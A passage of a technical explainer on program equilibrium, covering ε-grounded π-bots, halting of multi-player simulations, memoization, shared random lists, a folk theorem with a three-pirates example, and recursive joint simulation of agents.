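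Two copies that start with C gain nothing from forgiveness, because neither ever defects. Forgiveness helps against programs that reward cooperation but start with D. When the ε-grounded FairBot met the copying program that started with D, the players averaged 1.89 and 2.11. If player 1's program forgave 30% of defections, those averages would rise to 2.45 and 2.79. Forgiveness also helps when both programs start with D. If two such copies forgive 30% of defections, they cooperate with probability 0.73 when ε is 0.1, and 0.97 when ε is 0.01. A smaller ε helps here because it makes the chains longer, so the programs have more chances to forgive.

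### Punishing, protecting oneself and leading the way

When an opponent won't cooperate, Filan suggests that a program could either punish it or choose an action that gives the program's owner an acceptable result whatever the opponent does. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting does both. In other games, these can be different actions. For example, suppose taking money pays 2.7 dollars instead of 1, giving still sends the other player 3, and a new action, harming, costs the other player 2 and earns nothing. Both programs below start by giving and respond to giving by giving.

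- A self-protecting program answers taking with taking. An opponent that always takes earns 2.7 + 3ε, compared with 3 for giving, so giving is a best response only if ε is at most 0.1.
- A punishing program answers taking or harming with harming. An opponent that always takes earns 0.7 + 5ε, so giving remains a best response for ε up to 0.46.

The punishing program can use a larger ε and so run much shorter chains of simulations. But it gets nothing against an opponent that always takes, while the self-protecting program gets 2.43 when ε is 0.1. Punishment has little downside if the threat works, but a designer who expects many opponents to ignore the threat should prefer protection. Filan also raises the possibility of randomising between the two.

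Some opponents cooperate on terms that favour themselves. Oesterheld suggests remaining partly cooperative while punishing them enough to make the bias unprofitable. For example, two players might each demand a share of 10 dollars, with both getting nothing if their demands total more than 10. A program could start by demanding 5 and answer a demand of 5 with 5. If the opponent demands 6, the program could settle for 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise insist on 5. At ε = 0.1, an opponent that always demands 6 averages 4.32 dollars, less than the 5 it would get by demanding half. The program averages 2.88 against this opponent, but would get nothing by always insisting on 5.

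Oesterheld adds a third response: being slightly more cooperative than the opponent, in the hope of leading both players to a better outcome. It works best when cooperation comes in degrees. Suppose each player can contribute from 0 to 10 dollars, and each dollar contributed gives the other player 3 dollars. Two copying programs that start at 0 stay there. If each program instead contributes one dollar more than its simulated opponent, up to 10, contributions rise by a dollar with each level of simulation. With ε = 0.01, they average about 9.5 dollars per program.

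However, this rule rewards an opponent for holding back slightly. An opponent that always contributes 9 gets 10 in return, just as it would by contributing 10, and saves a dollar. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* reports a similar problem with NicerBot, which it describes as cooperating with probability ε more than it expects from its opponent, and which is not a best response to itself. If NicerBot simply adds ε, an opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − ε and still receive full cooperation. The version that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise matches its opponent doesn't have this flaw, because any increase in the opponent's cooperation raises NicerBot's.

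Randomising also fixes the contribution rule. If the program adds the extra dollar only with probability *g*, moving from 9 to 10 is worthwhile for the opponent whenever 3(1 − ε)(1 − *g*) ≥ 1, the same condition as for forgiveness. Contributions then rise more slowly, so the designer needs a smaller ε to reach high contributions.

In the interview, Oesterheld guessed that punishment alone is probably enough to determine which outcomes a program can hold in equilibrium. He expected that a robust program would also sometimes become more cooperative.

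### What one remembered action rules out

A π-bot's punishment lasts for only one simulated round, which is sometimes too short. Take a game between an employer, who trusts or watches a worker, and the worker, who is honest or steals (the employer's payoff first):

| | Worker is honest | Worker steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer trusts** | 3, 3 | 0, 10 |
| **Employer watches** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

The minimax payoffs are 0 for the employer and 2 for the worker. Trust and honesty give both players 3, so Tennenholtz's folk theorem implies that some program equilibrium produces this outcome. No π-bot for the employer can enforce it. The harshest policy that still trusts an honest worker is to watch whenever the simulated worker steals. Stealing from a trusting employer raises the worker's payoff by 7, while being watched lowers an honest worker's payoff by only 1. With ε = 0.05, a worker's program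 that steals a third of the time averages about 4.07 instead of 3, and occasional stealing beats honesty for every ε.

In the repeated game, grim trigger would stop the thefts. After the first theft, the employer would watch in every later round (19 on average), and the worker would lose at least 1 in each. A π-bot can't use this strategy because it receives only one simulated action. If that action is honest, the program can't detect whether the worker stole at a deeper level. Cooper and colleagues note that even in two-player games, the equilibria of these programs don't achieve every payoff covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

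The same game shows how a program can be less exploitable than the strategy it is based on. In the repeated game, a worker facing the employer's one-round punishment could average about 6.1 by stealing in every odd round and being honest in even rounds, when the employer is watching. A worker's program can't time its thefts this way, because it steals with the same probability in every run, so the best it can do is the 4.07.

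Win-stay lose-shift also can't be used here, although it depends only on the previous round. A player using it repeats their own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this lets two players recover quickly from an accidental defection. Suppose player 2 defects by mistake while player 1 cooperates. In the next round, player 1 switches to defecting and player 2 keeps defecting. Both then switch back to cooperating. Two tit for tat players would instead take turns defecting until another mistake.

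The right answer to an opponent's D is therefore D if the player's own last move was to cooperate and C if it was to defect. A π-bot receives the same input in both cases, so no policy can give the right answer in both. To find out its own last move, the program would have to simulate itself as well as the opponent. Each level would then start two new simulations, and the runs can multiply faster than the ε-chance of stopping ends them.

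## Simulating several players without running forever

Games with three or more players raise the same difficulty as win-stay lose-shift, because a program whose choice depends on several actions has to start several simulations. Suppose three players all submit an extension of the ε-grounded FairBot. With probability ε, it cooperates without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs both of the other programs, each with a fresh list of random numbers, and cooperates only if both cooperate.

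### Why the calls multiply

At ε = 0.1, each call starts two simulations with probability 0.9, or 1.8 on average. Each of those starts another 1.8, so the average number of simulations is 3.24 at the second level and about 357 at the tenth. In the two-player program, the average shrinks by a tenth at every level. Some branches of the larger tree die out, as Oesterheld says in the interview with Filan, but new simulations start faster than existing ones halt.

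A growing average doesn't prove that the program fails to halt, since a few enormous trees could account for it. To find the probability of halting, let *f*(*t*) be the probability that the tree of calls has depth at most *t*, where a program that runs nothing has depth 0. Then *f*(0) = ε. A tree has depth at most *t* if the program acts outright, or if it starts two simulations and both have depth at most *t* − 1. Therefore

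*f*(*t*) = ε + (1 − ε) *f*(*t* − 1)².

At ε = 0.1, the first few values are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107 and 0.1110, and they barely rise after that. The limit must satisfy *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*², which has the solutions 1 and ε/(1 − ε). If ε is below 1/2, *f* starts below ε/(1 − ε) and never exceeds it, so the halting probability is ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% at ε = 0.1. The three players' real runs use separate lists, so all three halt in only about one in 730 games. A single run halts even less often when ε is smaller, about 1% of the time at ε = 0.01.

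Cooper and colleagues prove a general rule. If each call directly starts more than one simulation on average, there is a positive probability that the program never halts. To see why, let *aₖ* be the probability that a call starts *k* simulations, and replace the right-hand side of the formula by

*g*(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + ...

The slope of *g* at *x* = 1 is the average number of simulations per call. If that slope exceeds 1, the curve is below the line *y* = *x* just to the left of 1. It must then cross the line at some lower point, and *f* can't rise past that point.

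A designer could satisfy the rule by raising ε, but the program would then ignore its opponents more often. A program that simulates two opponents needs an ε of at least 1/2, and one that simulates ten needs at least 0.9, so it would ignore its opponents at least nine times out of ten. Even at the smallest ε the rule allows, the average run time is infinite. With two opponents and ε = 1/2, the program halts with probability 1, but it runs one simulation on average at each level, and the average total is a sum over infinitely many levels.

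### Copying one player at random

In some games, one simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player who cooperates gives 1 to every player, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2. Each player gets 3 if everyone cooperates and 2 if everyone defects. A lone defector gets 4, while the other two players get 2 each.

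Each program can cooperate with probability ε and otherwise pick one of the other two players at random, run that player's program, and copy the result. Each call now starts 1 − ε simulations on average, so the programs halt.

To check that cooperation is an equilibrium, suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability *q*. Players 2 and 3 then each defect with some probability *p*. Player 2's program simulates player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and copies a defection with probability *q*. It simulates player 3 equally often and copies a defection with probability *p*. This gives

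*p* = (1 − ε)*q*/2 + (1 − ε)*p*/2, and so *p* = *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Defecting raises player 1's payoff by 1, and each defection by another player lowers it by 1. Player 1's net gain is therefore *q* − 2*p*, which is zero or negative when ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 0.1, a player who always defects loses about 0.64.

The players could also simulate one another in a fixed circle, with player 1 running player 2's program, player 2 running player 3's and player 3 running player 1's. If player 1 always defects, player 3 defects with probability 1 − ε and player 2 with probability (1 − ε)². Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in this arrangement for ε up to about 0.38.

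Both schemes rely on the fact that defecting in this game punishes everyone at once, so a program that copies a defection doesn't need to know who started it.

### A game in which the order of defections matters

Cooper and colleagues constructed another three-player game in which this information is essential. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to anyone else. Player 1 can take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3 (action P₂), do the reverse (P₃), or cooperate, which moves nothing. None of these actions affects player 1's own payoff.

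| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Player 2 defects | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 3 defects in response | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 1 also plays P₂ | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. Player 3's response and player 1's response each take back 3, so defection is unprofitable only if both punish. The last row also shows why player 1 must choose the right target. If player 1 had played P₃ by mistake, player 2 would have ended up with 11 and player 3 with 5.

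Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program and gets a defection. Player 2's program may have defected unprovoked, or it may have simulated player 3's program, found a defection and defected in response, as it should. A single simulation gives player 1's program the same result in both cases.

For example, when ε is 0.1, player 1's program simulates players 2 and 3 with probability 0.45 each and punishes whichever one it finds defecting. Players 2 and 3 each simulate the other with probability 0.9. If player 2 always defects, player 3 defects in response 90% of the time, which lowers player 2's payoff by 2.7 on average. Player 1 plays P₂ with probability 0.45 and P₃ with probability 0.405, the latter when it finds player 3 defecting in response. Their effects on player 2 nearly cancel, lowering its payoff by only 0.135 on average. Player 2 therefore gains about 2.17 overall by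 defecting.

Player 1 could instead simulate only player 2, with probability 0.9. This deters player 2, who would now lose 0.4 by defecting. But if player 3 defects, player 1's program often simulates player 2 responding to that defection, so it plays P₂, which gives player 2's money to player 3. Player 3 therefore gains 4.73 by defecting.

No other choice of probabilities works. Let player 1 simulate player 2 with probability *a* and player 3 with probability *b*, and let player 3 simulate player 2 with probability *c*. Player 2's gain from always defecting is

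5 − 3*c* − 3(*a* − *bc*).

Since *c* is below 1, this can be zero or negative only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 2/3. Deterring player 3 requires *b* to exceed *a* by more than 2/3, so no program can deter both. Cooper and colleagues show that player 1 does no better by punishing the player it did not find defecting.

Two simpler ideas also fail in this game. If players 2 and 3 never simulated anyone, player 1's program could run both of theirs, still halt, and identify any defector. But player 1 can take only 3 from a defector who gains 5. In the second idea, every program runs both opponents' programs with ε at 1/2. Each opponent would then punish a defection at most half the time, so a player who always defected would lose no more than 3 on average.

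### Making every simulation stop at the same point

A commenter on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests giving each program a budget of computing steps, or "gas", and letting it pass part of that budget to the simulations it starts. Every run would then end, but a program with less than the full budget could infer that it was being simulated and behave well only then.

The calls multiplied in the first example because each simulation had its own random numbers and so its own chance of continuing. With enough branches, at least one almost always continues. If all the simulations at the same depth had to stop together, extra branches would not make the tree deeper.

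*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had already used this idea in a setting where players can commit to revealing private information. According to Cooper and colleagues, the programs in that paper use a shared random device that detects how deeply nested each program is and gives all programs at the same depth the same signal to stop or continue. The programs must also return the probabilities of their actions, so one simulation of each opponent reveals its whole strategy.

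Cooper and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025, need no such device and observe only single actions. In their setup, a program that simulates an opponent also supplies the opponent's list of random numbers. In the simplest version, the program removes the first entry from its own list and gives the rest to every simulation. All programs at the same level of simulation therefore read the same number, and each deeper level reads the next one. All branches stop together at the first number below ε.

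The full version also looks further back than one level:

```
many-player ε-grounded π-bot (other programs, r₀, r₁, r₂, ...):
    T = position of the first number below ε
    for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
        for every player j, including this program's owner:
            run player j's program against the others,
                with the list r[T+1−t], r[T+2−t], ...
            record the result as j's action in round t
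    return π(the whole record)
```

The first line finds the program's time step, *T*, which is the number of simulated rounds before its own action. Positions start at 0, so a program whose first number is below ε has a time step of 0. Such a program skips the loop and returns its starting action, which is the action π gives for an empty record.

Otherwise, the outer loop goes through the earlier rounds in order. For round 1, the program removes *T* entries from its list, so the list begins with the number below ε. Every program that receives this list has a time step of 0. For round 2, it removes *T* − 1 entries, which gives the programs a time step of 1. For round *T*, it removes only the first entry.

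The inner loop runs every player's program, including another copy of the simulating program, so the record contains the player's own earlier actions, which win-stay lose-shift requires. The last line applies the policy to the complete record of *T* rounds, whereas the policy in Oesterheld's two-player π-bot receives only one action. The policy can also use *r*₀ to make random choices, because no simulated program receives that number.

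A simulated program can compute its own time step, but not how many entries another program removed from the list before passing it on. The remaining numbers are as random as those in a real run. A program with a time step of 2 therefore can't determine whether its action is real or part of another program's record, just as players in the repeated game don't know whether they are in the last round.

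### Tracing one list

For example, if three of these programs play with ε = 0.1 and player 1's list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the first number below 0.1 is in position 3, counting from 0, so *T* = 3. Player 1's program carries out the first three rows of this table and then chooses its real action in the fourth.

| Round | List | Time step | Earlier rounds in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, ... | 0 | none |
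| 2 | 0.81, 0.04, ... | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, ... | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 (real) | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, ... | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Each simulated program builds its own record in the same way. In round 3, for instance, player 2's program receives the list starting with 0.35. It runs all three programs on the list starting with 0.04, then on the list starting with 0.81, and responds to those two rounds.

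Suppose the three players are playing the payoff-transfer game, and player 2 submits a program that defects whenever its time step is at least 1. The other two programs start by cooperating and punish whoever defects first. In round 1, everyone cooperates. In round 2, player 2 defects and player 3 cooperates. In round 3, players 2 and 3 both defect and player 1 plays P₂.

In round 4, player 1's program has all nine actions in its record. Although both players defected in round 3, only player 2 defected in round 2, so the program plays P₂ again. Once the order of defections is known, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium of this game if ε is small enough.

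The longer record also helps the employer who could not catch an occasional thief. If the worker steals in round 2 and is honest in round 3, the theft is still in the record in round 4, so the employer's program can follow grim trigger.

Cooper and colleagues define two versions of the program. In a correlated program game, the correlated ε-grounded π-bot uses the shared list to find its time step, so all three real programs would have the list in the table and the same record of rounds 1 to 3. If a simulated program consults its private list, a marker replaces its action in the record. In an uncorrelated program game, the uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bot uses its private list. Player 1's program can't obtain player 2's private numbers, so it runs player 2's program on its own numbers. The real programs then usually have different time steps and records. This greatly affects which outcomes they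 can enforce, but the halting results are the same because all the simulations within one run still use one list.

### When the programs halt

The programs halt against one another with probability 1 even if every player chooses a different ε, as long as all the values are positive. The first number in the list below the smallest ε is below every player's ε, so any program that receives a list starting there stops at once. Each simulation starts later in the list than the run that called it, and none starts beyond that number, so the tree of simulations has finite depth.

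With different values of ε, however, the programs' rounds no longer match. Suppose player 3 uses ε = 0.5 in the example above, while players 1 and 2 keep 0.1. With the same list, player 3's program stops searching at 0.35 and finds a time step of 1. It runs all three programs on the list starting with 0.35 and records the results as round 1. Its own copy has a time step of 0 on that list and plays its starting action. The programs of players 1 and 2 pass over 0.35 and have a time step of 2, so they respond to two earlier rounds that are missing from player 3's record. All the simulations still halt by the time they reach 0.04, but the three programs are no longer simulating the same repeated game.

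In the interview, Filan found it "kind of sad" that the good properties seemed to depend on everybody using the same time-step scheme. Oesterheld called this a drawback compared with the original two-player bots. He thought that slightly different values of ε would make the outcome harder to analyse but wouldn't make the whole approach fail. Many-player bots with different values still cooperate with certainty, as two ε-grounded FairBots do, if they all start by cooperating and defect only after finding a defection, because none of them ever finds one. Policies that call for particular actions in particular rounds are more vulnerable to differences in ε.

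A second theorem covers games in which one player submits something else entirely. This is the case that matters for equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs still halt with probability 1 if the foreign program meets these conditions when it runs the submitted programs against one another:

- It never runs its own code.
- It passes on its list with no more than a fixed number *c* of entries removed from the front.
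- It starts only finitely many of these runs, and it halts if all of them halt.
- It doesn't use lists that a random draw would produce with probability zero.

CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot run no other programs, so they qualify automatically. A program also qualifies, with *c* = 0, if it runs both opponents on its own unchanged list and defects when either of them defects. The last condition excludes a program that gives its opponents a specially made list, such as 0.5 repeated forever, because a grounded bot with ε = 0.1 would never finish searching such a list.

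The foreign program may pass on its list unchanged, so a simulation no longer always starts further along the list than the run that called it. But the foreign program never runs itself, so it never runs at two consecutive levels, and the grounded bots between its levels always remove at least one entry. It could still skip the number that would have stopped its opponents, so the proof uses a stretch of *c* + 1 consecutive numbers below the smallest ε of the grounded bots. If the foreign program receives a list at the start of such a stretch and removes up to *c* entries, the next program's list still begins with a number below its own ε, and it stops. With ε = 0.1 and *c* = 2, any three consecutive numbers have a one in a thousand chance of forming such a stretch, and an endless list contains one with probability 1.

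The theorem does not extend to two foreign programs. If players 2 and 3 each submitted a program that simply copied the other, those two programs would call each other forever, whatever player 1 did.

These proofs also idealise the computer. Each entry in the list is a real number with infinitely many digits, and a program might have to read arbitrarily many of them to decide whether the number is below ε. Cooper and colleagues assume that this comparison takes no time and that the policy π always produces an answer.

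### Storing results

A tree of finite depth can still be enormous. With *n* identical bots, a run with time step 1 makes *n* calls, each of which returns immediately, so there are 1 + *n* runs including the one at the top. A run with time step 2 calls *n* programs with time step 0 and *n* with time step 1, which gives

1 + *n* + *n*(1 + *n*) = (1 + *n*)².

In general, a run with time step *T* involves (1 + *n*)ᵀ runs in all. The short list in the example leads to 64 runs. With three players and *T* = 10, the total is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576.

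Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. In the example, player 1's program runs player 2's program on the list starting with 0.04, and so do all three programs in round 2 and all three in round 3. The programs are deterministic once they have their lists, so all these runs return the same action. With memoization, the computer stores the result of each run and looks it up when the same call recurs, so it needs to run each program only once for each starting position in the list. With *n* programs and *T* starting positions, this leaves at most *nT* distinct simulations. For three players and *T* = 10, that is 30 instead of about a million.

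| *T*, with three players | Runs without storage | Distinct simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 64 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 30 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 60 |

This works only if all the nested runs use the same store. In practice, the interpreter that executes the programs would probably have to maintain it.

Without storage, the expected run time is infinite for small ε, although the programs halt with probability 1. At ε = 0.1 with three players, each additional time step is 0.9 times as likely as the one before it but takes four times as many runs, so later steps add more and more to the expected run time. Cooper and colleagues prove that if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2, every program with an ε below 1 has an infinite expected run time.

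With storage, the expected run time is finite. For three identical bots with ε = 0.1, the mean time step is 9, so the computer carries out 27 distinct simulations on average. Each program also needs time to apply its policy to a record that grows with every round. Cooper and colleagues prove that if this time grows at most polynomially with the record's length, the expected run time grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value any player uses. For a policy that takes time proportional to the record's length, as grim trigger does when it reads through the rounds once, the bound grows as 1/ε², so halving a small ε roughly quadruples it.

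## What can be enforced with shared randomness

Many-player ε-grounded π-bots halt with probability 1 whether or not they share a random list, but sharing one lets them enforce many more outcomes. If three real programs share the list traced earlier, they all choose their real actions in round 4 of the same imaginary game. With private lists, player 1's program might choose its real action in round 4 of one imaginary game while player 2's chooses in round 11 of another.

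In the earlier matching game, the players receive 2 and 1 if both choose *a*, and 1 and 2 if both choose *b*. Suppose both programs choose *a* when their time step is even and *b* when it is odd. With a shared list, they always match. At ε = 0.1, the time step is even about 53% of the time, so the players average 1.53 and 1.47. With private lists, they match about half the time and average 0.78 and 0.73.

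A program still can't determine whether its round is the real one. At ε = 0.1, if the imaginary game reaches round 4, there is a 10% chance that round 4 is the real round and a 90% chance that a later round is, regardless of what happened in rounds 1 to 3. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes the programs as playing one "mental repeated game", in which chance determines only which round counts.

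### Why the payoffs match those of a repeated game

Cooper and colleagues prove that the match with a repeated game is exact. Suppose every player but one submits a correlated ε-grounded π-bot with the same ε, and the remaining player submits any program that halts against them with probability 1. Then for every player,

expected payoff in the program game = ε × expected total payoff in the repeated game.

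The repeated game ends after each round with probability ε, and the owner of each π-bot follows its policy π. The remaining program also defines a strategy in this game, however its code works. For each possible record of three rounds, its action at time step 3 is that player's move in round 4, and likewise for every other round.

As with two players, the real round corresponds to the last round of the repeated game, whose expected payoff is ε times the expected total payoff of the game. The correspondence is now exact because all the real programs have the same record, so their actions follow the same joint distribution as the moves in that last round.

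The remaining player can now time its actions, which was impossible against a two-player π-bot. In the employer-worker game, the worker's program can find its time step from the shared list and steal in every odd round. If the employer's program punished each theft for only one round, the worker would average about 6.1 at ε = 0.05, just as in the repeated game.

But the employer's program can follow grim trigger instead. Suppose the worker's program steals for the first time in some round. With probability ε that round is real, and the worker gets 10 instead of 3. Otherwise the real round comes later, when the employer is watching, and the worker gets at most 2 instead of 3. Stealing therefore doesn't pay if

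7ε ≤ 1 − ε, or ε ≤ 1/8.

The same reasoning works in other games. If a player can gain at most *G* by deviating in the real round, and the punishment leaves the player at least *L* worse off in any later round, the player has no incentive to deviate as long as ε ≤ *L*/(*G* + *L*).

### The folk theorem

A small enough ε satisfies this condition whenever *L* is positive. This is the core of the folk theorem that Cooper and colleagues prove for correlated ε-grounded π-bots. If payoffs are feasible with correlation and give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, then for some ε, a program equilibrium of these bots gives the players exactly those payoffs.

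Each player's agreed payoff must be strictly above their minimax payoff because of *L*. If the two were equal, the harshest punishment would not lower that player's average payoff, and no positive ε would satisfy the condition. Tennenholtz's theorem covers these borderline payoffs because CliqueBot-style programs detect a deviation before anyone acts. However, it leaves out payoffs that require coordinated random choices, such as 1.5 each in the game with *a* and *b*, which players can achieve with a shared list.

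The players can average exactly 1.5 without flipping a coin by following a fixed schedule, choosing *a* in some rounds and *b* in the others, so that the probabilities of the *a* rounds add up to one half. Cooper and colleagues use a 1991 lemma by Eric Maskin and Drew Fudenberg, which guarantees a suitable schedule for any feasible payoffs once ε is small enough. This schedule also keeps each player's expected payoff from any round onwards close to the target. Otherwise a player might reach a long run of bad rounds in which punishment would be no worse than sticking to the schedule.

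Punishers sometimes have to be unpredictable. If they chose their actions using the shared list, the punished player could read the same numbers, predict each action and choose the best response to it. Punishers therefore randomise with their private lists, which is one reason a correlated program game needs private lists.

The theorem also covers many outcomes that nobody would choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger can enforce a payoff of 1.01 for each player as well as a payoff of 3. Oesterheld says in the interview that he has "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems because they include so many equilibria in which a given player does badly, though game theorists often treat them as good news. He sees one small advantage in shared randomness, which is that the available payoffs form a continuous region, so players looking for a compromise aren't limited to a few isolated points.

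### Three pirates and a lawyer

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate (C), defect by running off with more than a fair share (D), or hire a lawyer (L).

- If everyone cooperates, each pirate gets 10.
- Defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If all three defect, only pirates 1 and 2 get away with the gold.
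- A lone lawyer costs the pirate who hired them 1 piece if nobody defects, and has no effect if somebody does.
- If at least two pirates hire lawyers, every pirate gets 9, whatever the third one does.

The table gives the payoffs to pirates 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Pirate 2 | Pirate 3 | Pirate 1 plays C | Pirate 1 plays D | Pirate 1 plays L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 10, 10, 10 | 14, 0, 0 | 9, 10, 10 |
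| C | D | 0, 0, 14 | 14, 0, 14 | 0, 0, 14 |
| C | L | 10, 10, 9 | 14, 0, 0 | 9, 9, 9 |
| D | C | 0, 14, 0 | 14, 14, 0 | 0, 14, 0 |
| D | D | 0, 14, 14 | 14, 14, 0 | 0, 14, 14 |
| D | L | 0, 14, 0 | 14, 14, 0 | 9, 9, 9 |
| L | C | 10, 9, 10 | 14, 0, 0 | 9, 9, 9 |
| L | D | 0, 0, 14 | 14, 0, 14 | 9, 9, 9 |
| L | L | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |

Two pirates can hold the third to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so no pirate's minimax payoff is above 9. (Pirate 3's is 0, because pirates 1 and 2 can both defect and leave nothing.) Equal sharing gives each pirate strictly more, 10, so the folk theorem applies. The paper's appendix gives a policy that all three programs can use: play C if every action in the record is C, and L otherwise.

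To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose that pirate 1 submits a different program, and consider the first round in which it does anything other than cooperate. If that round is real, the other two cooperate and pirate 1 gets at most 14, a gain of 4. If the real round comes later, both of the others hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9, a loss of 1. Deviating is therefore unprofitable when

4ε ≤ 1 − ε, or ε ≤ 1/5.

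For example, DefectBot gets 14 with probability ε and 9 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 9.5 at ε = 0.1, 10 at ε = 0.2, and 10.5 at ε = 0.3. Waiting a few rounds before defecting makes a deviation less likely to matter, but doesn't change whether it raises the deviator's expected payoff.

Pirate 1's program could also decide at random whether to defect. It could read a number that comes after the one that sets the time step on the shared list, and defect in every round if that number is below 3/4. This doesn't help either, because the other programs run pirate 1's program on the same list. If pirate 1's program is going to defect in the real game, they detect the defection in round 1, unless round 1 is itself the real round.

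The shared list is essential here because one lawyer alone has no effect. If pirate 2 hired a lawyer and pirate 3 cooperated, a defecting pirate 1 would still get 14. Because pirates 2 and 3 have identical records, they always punish together.

### Hiding actions that use private numbers

Identical records are harder to guarantee when a program also uses its private list. A correlated ε-grounded π-bot can't obtain another player's private numbers, so it gives its own private list to the programs it simulates. If those programs used that list to choose their actions, pirate 2's record might show a defection where pirate 3's showed cooperation, and the two pirates would no longer be playing the same imaginary game.

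Screening prevents this. If a simulated program consults the private list, the record shows a marker in place of its action. Every real program records the same marker, however different the private lists are. A program that only passes the private list on to its own simulations doesn't trigger the marker, since those simulations are screened too.

The check detects whether a program reads its private numbers, even if they don't affect its output. A program that reads a private number, multiplies it by zero and then cooperates gets a marker, although it would cooperate every time. A more exact check would have to determine whether a program's output depends on its private list, and Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Checking access is easier, because the software that runs the programs can monitor the memory that holds the private list.

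The bots must treat a marker as a deviation because otherwise any program could hide a defection by reading one private number first. The pirates' policy does this automatically, since a marker is not a C.

Private numbers can also help a program escape a punishment aimed at a particular action. Oesterheld's example is a thief who could steal any of 20 resources and can be stopped only by being caught at the right one. Oesterheld calls any private randomness in a game like this "a little bit fishy". Suppose the thief's program picks its target with a private number. A guard's program that simulates it with a different private number might see it steal resource 7 while the real thief takes resource 12. The simulation would identify the right resource only one time in 20.

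Punishers also trigger markers when they randomise privately, and the other programs must not punish them for it. Suppose player 3's program uses a private number in round 2, and player 2's program punishes it unpredictably from round 3 onwards. The record then contains markers for both players, but player 1's program can identify player 3 as the first to deviate because player 3's marker came first.

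Filan objects that a rule against private randomness seems hard to coordinate on, because a programmer might reasonably think that their private numbers are theirs to use. Oesterheld agrees and says that in some games private randomness doesn't help the player who uses it, so there may be no need to punish it. Sometimes it also has a legitimate purpose, such as choosing a password. If a program had to choose its password in round 3 using only the shared list, every other program could compute the password. The others could then log in and steal from the player, and the scheme could deter theft only by punishing it. Filan adds that the theft might be part of the equilibrium the players had settled on.

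This objection matters because simulation is supposed to make a program's exact code unimportant. In the pirates' game, a program that always cooperates but reads one private number would be treated like a defector and get 9 in most games. A designer can't simply exempt harmless uses of private numbers, because a marker looks the same whether it hides a C or a D.

Cooper and colleagues suggest a milder alternative to punishing forever. The bots could assume that the most profitable deviation possible is behind a marker, and punish only until that deviation would have been unprofitable. In the pirates' case, they would assume a gain of 4 and take back 1 per round. At ε = 0.1, six rounds of lawyers are enough, allowing for the chance that the game ends sooner. The program that read a private number by accident would then return to equal sharing.

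### Where the shared numbers could come from

A trusted third party could generate one list of random numbers and give it to every program. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that players without such a party could agree to use the same "natural" source of randomness. Cooper and colleagues describe a third option, in which the players create the shared numbers themselves.

Each player picks a random string of *k* bits, called a seed, and includes it in the program they submit. The programs combine the seeds with XOR, which gives 1 in each position where an odd number of seeds have a 1. For example, 1011, 0110 and 0011 combine to 1110. Every program then feeds the result into the same pseudorandom generator to produce the list.

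No player can bias the result if at least one of the others picks a seed uniformly at random. Suppose player 1 always submits 0000 and player 2 picks uniformly at random from all 16 strings. Each of the 16 results is then equally likely, whatever player 3 submits. But the players must choose their seeds without seeing each other's. A player who knew the other two seeds could choose one that produced any result, including one with a time step that suited them.

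A seed of finite length can produce only a finite number of lists, so there is a latest possible time step. A program that reaches it must be making its real choice, because no other program could be simulating it from a later step. It can then defect without being punished. With ten-bit seeds there are only 1,024 lists, and at ε = 0.1 the latest time step is likely to be around 66. A pirate could check all the lists in advance and submit a program that defects only on the one with the latest time step. The pirate would gain 4 gold pieces once in 1,024 games, or about 0.004 per game.

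In principle, if everyone knows which round is last, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can unravel backward from that round, no matter how rarely the programs reach it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds will prevent this in practice. With 128-bit seeds, nobody could check every list to find the longest time step, and the gain from defecting at that step would be negligible. They leave a full analysis to future work.

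### One simulation that everyone watches

Someone could run a single simulation and show it to all the players, instead of giving each program the random numbers to run its own. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study a device that does this for AI agents, their term for anything from a short script to a large language model.

Simulating the game once isn't enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the prisoner's dilemma, and then play it for real. The simulated agents had no simulation to watch, so the real agents know they are real and both defect. The simulated agents can't improve this outcome by cooperating, because the real agents will defect whatever the simulated ones do.

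The device therefore gives the simulated agents a simulation of their own, and so on, with a small chance of refusing at each level:

```
play (agent 1, agent 2):
    with probability ε: history = empty
    otherwise: history = play(agent 1, agent 2)
    add both agents' actions, given this history
    return history
```

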